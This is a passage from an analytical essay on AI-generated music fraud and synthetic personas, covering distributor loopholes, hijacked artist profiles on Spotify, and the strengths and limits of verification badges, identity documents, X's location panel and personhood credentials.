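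The distribution chain makes this possible. Musicians normally send their songs to a distributor instead of uploading them to Spotify themselves. The distributor delivers recordings to the streaming services in bulk, along with metadata such as the title, artist, songwriter and record label. Chorus.fm's *Fake AI Albums Flooding Spotify* quotes Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge as saying that the process effectively runs "on the honor system". The distributor takes its customer's word about who the artist is, and the streaming service relies on the distributor. Photo agencies had a similar weakness when they accepted pictures of the war in Iran from a source they had already approved.

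Each company in the supply chain can pass responsibility to another. In the Foley case, Spotify said it had flagged the problem to SoundOn, the distributor. Tidal told Michigan Public that all platforms were receiving AI tracks through outside distributors, and a Spotify spokesman said that "bad actors" exploit gaps in a complex supply chain. In an earlier statement that MyJoyOnline reprinted, Spotify said it was testing ways for leading distributors to stop these attacks at the source. Maiberg still found in September that neither the services nor the distributors were taking responsibility.

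TIME (2026) reports that an AI song placed on the singer Ormella's pages was played about 1,000 times on its first day, worth a few dollars to the scammer. The same song appeared on another singer's pages with a different title and artwork. At $3 a page, one song on 500 pages would bring in $1,500 without the scammer having to build an audience for any of them.

### Why corroboration misses a borrowed identity

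Checking whether Lathe of Heaven exists would not have revealed the fake single, because the band is real, it has fans, and Spotify had verified it. None of this showed who had released the song. Verification may even make such a page more attractive to scammers, because listeners have more reason to trust what they find there.

The useful evidence is whatever connects a particular release to the artist, or fails to:

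| Evidence | What may look wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and style | Another singer, or a genre the band has never played | A guest singer or a change of direction |
| Cover art | A different logo or style | A new designer |
| Distributor | A company the artist has never used | The artist has changed distributor |
| Payout destination | Royalties go to a new recipient | The artist has signed to a new label |
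| Recording | The same audio appears on unrelated artists' pages | A licensed sample or a mistake in delivery |

Fans can judge the voice and the artwork. Maiberg writes that any follower of Lathe of Heaven would have noticed at once that the singer was not Gage Allison. Only distributors and streaming services can compare payout destinations. Services can easily match identical recordings, but that signal will probably not last because operators can generate a different song for every page at almost no cost.

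A content classifier is more useful against hijacking than against invented artists. If a band has released only human-made music for ten years and the classifier flags its new single as AI-generated, the service has good reason to ask the band before publishing it. The flag would not prove fraud, since the band may have started using AI, but a real band can easily answer the question.

Scammers can also create a new profile for a real person. Hansen and Sandnes (2026), in *Eirunn fra Tromsø fant KI-versjon av seg selv på Spotify*, report that the Norwegian singer Eirunn ran into obstacles when she tried to have a fake profile of herself removed. Spotify told Hansen and Sandnes that it had tightened its rules. In such a case, the victim has to prove her identity to a platform that has already accepted the impostor.

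### What Artist Profile Protection changes

On 24 March 2026, Spotify introduced Artist Profile Protection, an optional feature that lets artists approve or reject each release before it appears on their profile. Previously, artists could report a wrongly placed release, even before it went live, but they had to notice it first. Bushey (2026), in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music*, reports that Apple Music and YouTube Music have similar tools.

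The feature protects against hijacking better than a badge does because it relies on the artist, who alone knows whether the release is genuine. A scammer who can persuade a distributor that he is Lathe of Heaven must now also get the band's approval.

The feature protects only artists who have switched it on and who check their notifications. Maiberg's song went live more than five months after the feature launched. Artists who have died need an estate or a label to do this for them, and a musician who has secured one service may still be exposed on others. The feature also cannot stop somebody from opening a new profile under the same name. It makes the dashboard login more valuable to thieves, who could use it to approve releases.

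Ormella told TIME that her audience was large enough to be worth exploiting, but her profile was not high enough for her accounts to be "really protected". Artist Profile Protection could help musicians in her position more than verification does, if it does not require a large audience.

### Identity documents

Spotify bases its badges on public evidence, while other platforms ask for private evidence, most often a government identity document. LinkedIn, for example, shows a verification mark on a member's profile after a partner company has checked the member's document.

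A good identity check establishes that a person with a certain name exists and that the person who took the check matches the photograph, but not who will use the account afterwards. An operator can pay someone to pass the check and hand over the login, but needs another willing person for each account.

An identity document also does not verify an account's claims. Martins could have been a real person with a valid passport and still have sold another photographer's pictures.

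### Displays of an account's location

In November 2025, X added a panel to profiles showing the country or region where it believes the account is based, when the account opened, and how many times its username has changed. Users soon noticed that several popular accounts posing as patriotic Americans appeared to operate from South Asia, Africa or Eastern Europe.

X's location panel tests where a persona claims to live, a claim many political personas make, without asking for a document. The evidence comes from X's own technical records, so it is closer to account behavior than to outside corroboration. X warns that recent travel can make the location wrong, and so can a VPN, a service that routes a user's connection through another place. Even a correct location doesn't show whether a persona is synthetic, because a real American may live in Lagos and an operator may invent American voters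 from an office in Ohio. Operators abroad can also pay someone in the right country to run the accounts.

The panel probably worked best in its first days, when operators weren't expecting it, so its early results are a poor guide to how many personas it will catch later.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way to prove that an account holder is a person without revealing which person. It works as follows:

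1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives them a digital credential.
2. The person keeps the credential on a phone or computer.
3. When the person joins a website, the device produces a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential. It also produces a pseudonym specific to that website.
4. The same credential always yields the same pseudonym on that website, so the website can recognise an attempt to open a second account.
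5. The person's pseudonyms on different websites have no visible connection, even if the issuer and the websites compare their records.

The proposal relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. It would mainly limit the number of accounts, which would raise the cost of running personas in bulk. With one issuer and one account allowed per person, 1,000 personas require 1,000 people. If a website accepts four issuers, one person may be able to obtain four credentials, and 250 people would be enough. Accepting more issuers is fairer to users who distrust or cannot reach one of them, but it also makes each persona cheaper.

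People can still rent out their credentials, so, as with aged accounts, requiring one deters only operators whose personas each earn less than the rental price. Banning an account is more effective when credentials are required, because the operator must rent another credential and the person who lent the old one can no longer join that website. People who do not care about the website lose nothing from the ban.

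The privacy guarantee also helps people who rent out credentials. If nobody can connect the uses of a credential across websites, nobody can notice that it is suddenly active on 40 of them. Weakening the guarantee would expose some rentals but also let issuers and websites track honest users.

The best-known deployment is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It enrols people by photographing their irises, and the dating app Tinder began testing it in Japan in 2025. Reports in 2023 described traders in China selling credentials obtained from people in poorer countries, as the theory predicts. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting data in the country.

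### What each scheme proves

| Scheme | What it establishes | Who checks | What a renter or seller of identities can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Spotify | The profile appears to represent a real artist with a lasting audience | Spotify | Attach a real performer's name and face to somebody else's music |
| AI Persona badge | The public identity appears to be AI-generated | Spotify, or the operator by declaration | Use a real person's picture, with or without permission |
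| Artist Profile Protection | Whoever controls the profile approved the release | The artist | Open a new profile, or take over the artist's login |
| Identity document | A particular person passed a check | The platform or its contractor | Pass the check and hand over the account |
| X's location panel | Where the account appears to operate | X | Run accounts from the country they claim |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person with a limited number of credentials | The issuer | Lend a credential to an operator |

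None of these schemes shows that the account holder's life story is true or that a person wrote the posts. Someone with a valid credential could let an AI agent write everything. That may be acceptable on a site that only wants to limit the number of accounts, but not on one where people rely on each other's personal experience, such as the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment.

### Genuine people with little to show

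The main objection to checking personas against off-platform evidence is that many genuine people have left little of it. A new musician may eventually get concerts and press coverage, but one who cannot travel or afford equipment may never have any. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so a document check excludes them.

Spotify replies that it may also consider artists who are gaining cultural importance but have not reached its listening threshold. Every profile, verified or not, also has a section on career milestones, releases and touring. This helps listeners judge for themselves, although a beginner's section will be nearly empty. A better remedy would be to let small artists request a review and choose the evidence, such as a video call or a letter from a music teacher. That would take more staff time per artist, and Spotify limits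 its reviews to keep the number manageable.

Anonymous users may have plenty of evidence of who they are but good reasons not to show it. A dissident, a victim of abuse or a worker who criticises an employer could be in danger if the evidence leaked. A government can use X's panel to see which critics appear to live within its reach, and X lets users display a broader region instead of a country to reduce this risk. A personhood credential protects anonymous users far better in principle, because it shows the website only that they are people. Enrolling is still risky if the government they fear issues the credential.

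Document checks also create collections of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer service contractor and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A platform can reduce this risk by receiving only the result of a check and requiring the contractor to delete the images, but users cannot verify that this happens.

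### When a missing badge looks like guilt

Spotify warns that a profile without the Verified badge may have too few listeners for a review. A missing badge may still be reason for suspicion, depending on the size of the artist's audience. Suppose that 1% of artists are invented and that Spotify never verifies them. If it has verified a share v of real artists, the chance that an unverified artist is invented is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99(1 − v)).

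| | Artists with many listeners | Artists with few listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Real artists with the badge | 99% | 5% |
| Chance that an unverified artist is invented | 50% | 1% |

A missing badge would raise the chance that a popular artist is synthetic from 1% to about 50%, but it would hardly change the chance for an unknown artist. The badge is therefore most informative about the artists whom listeners could most easily investigate themselves.

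Listeners are unlikely to make this distinction, and Spotify could help them by marking small profiles as "not yet reviewed". A missing badge can currently mean either that Spotify reviewed the profile and found too little evidence, or that it never reviewed the profile.

### Coverage without error rates

Spotify has published its criteria, the number of verified artists and the approximate number of AI Personas it has labelled, but no false positive rate for either badge. At launch it acknowledged it would not get everything right from the first day. The error rate matters a great deal because few of the profiles under review are likely to be AI Personas.

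Suppose Spotify reviews 300,000 profiles, of which 3,000 are AI Personas, and labels 90% of those correctly. If it also wrongly labels one real artist in 1,000, about 300 real artists receive the badge, and one label in ten is wrong. At an error rate of one in 100, nearly 3,000 real artists receive it, and more than half of the labels are wrong. Each mislabeled artist would lose recommendations. Schmahl notes that the final decision rests with Spotify.

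Successful appeals would give a minimum estimate of the mistakes, because some mislabelled artists won't notice the notification or know how to respond. To measure the rest, Spotify would have to audit random samples, as a stock library would. A sample of labelled artists would show how many are real, and a sample of verified artists would show how many are invented.
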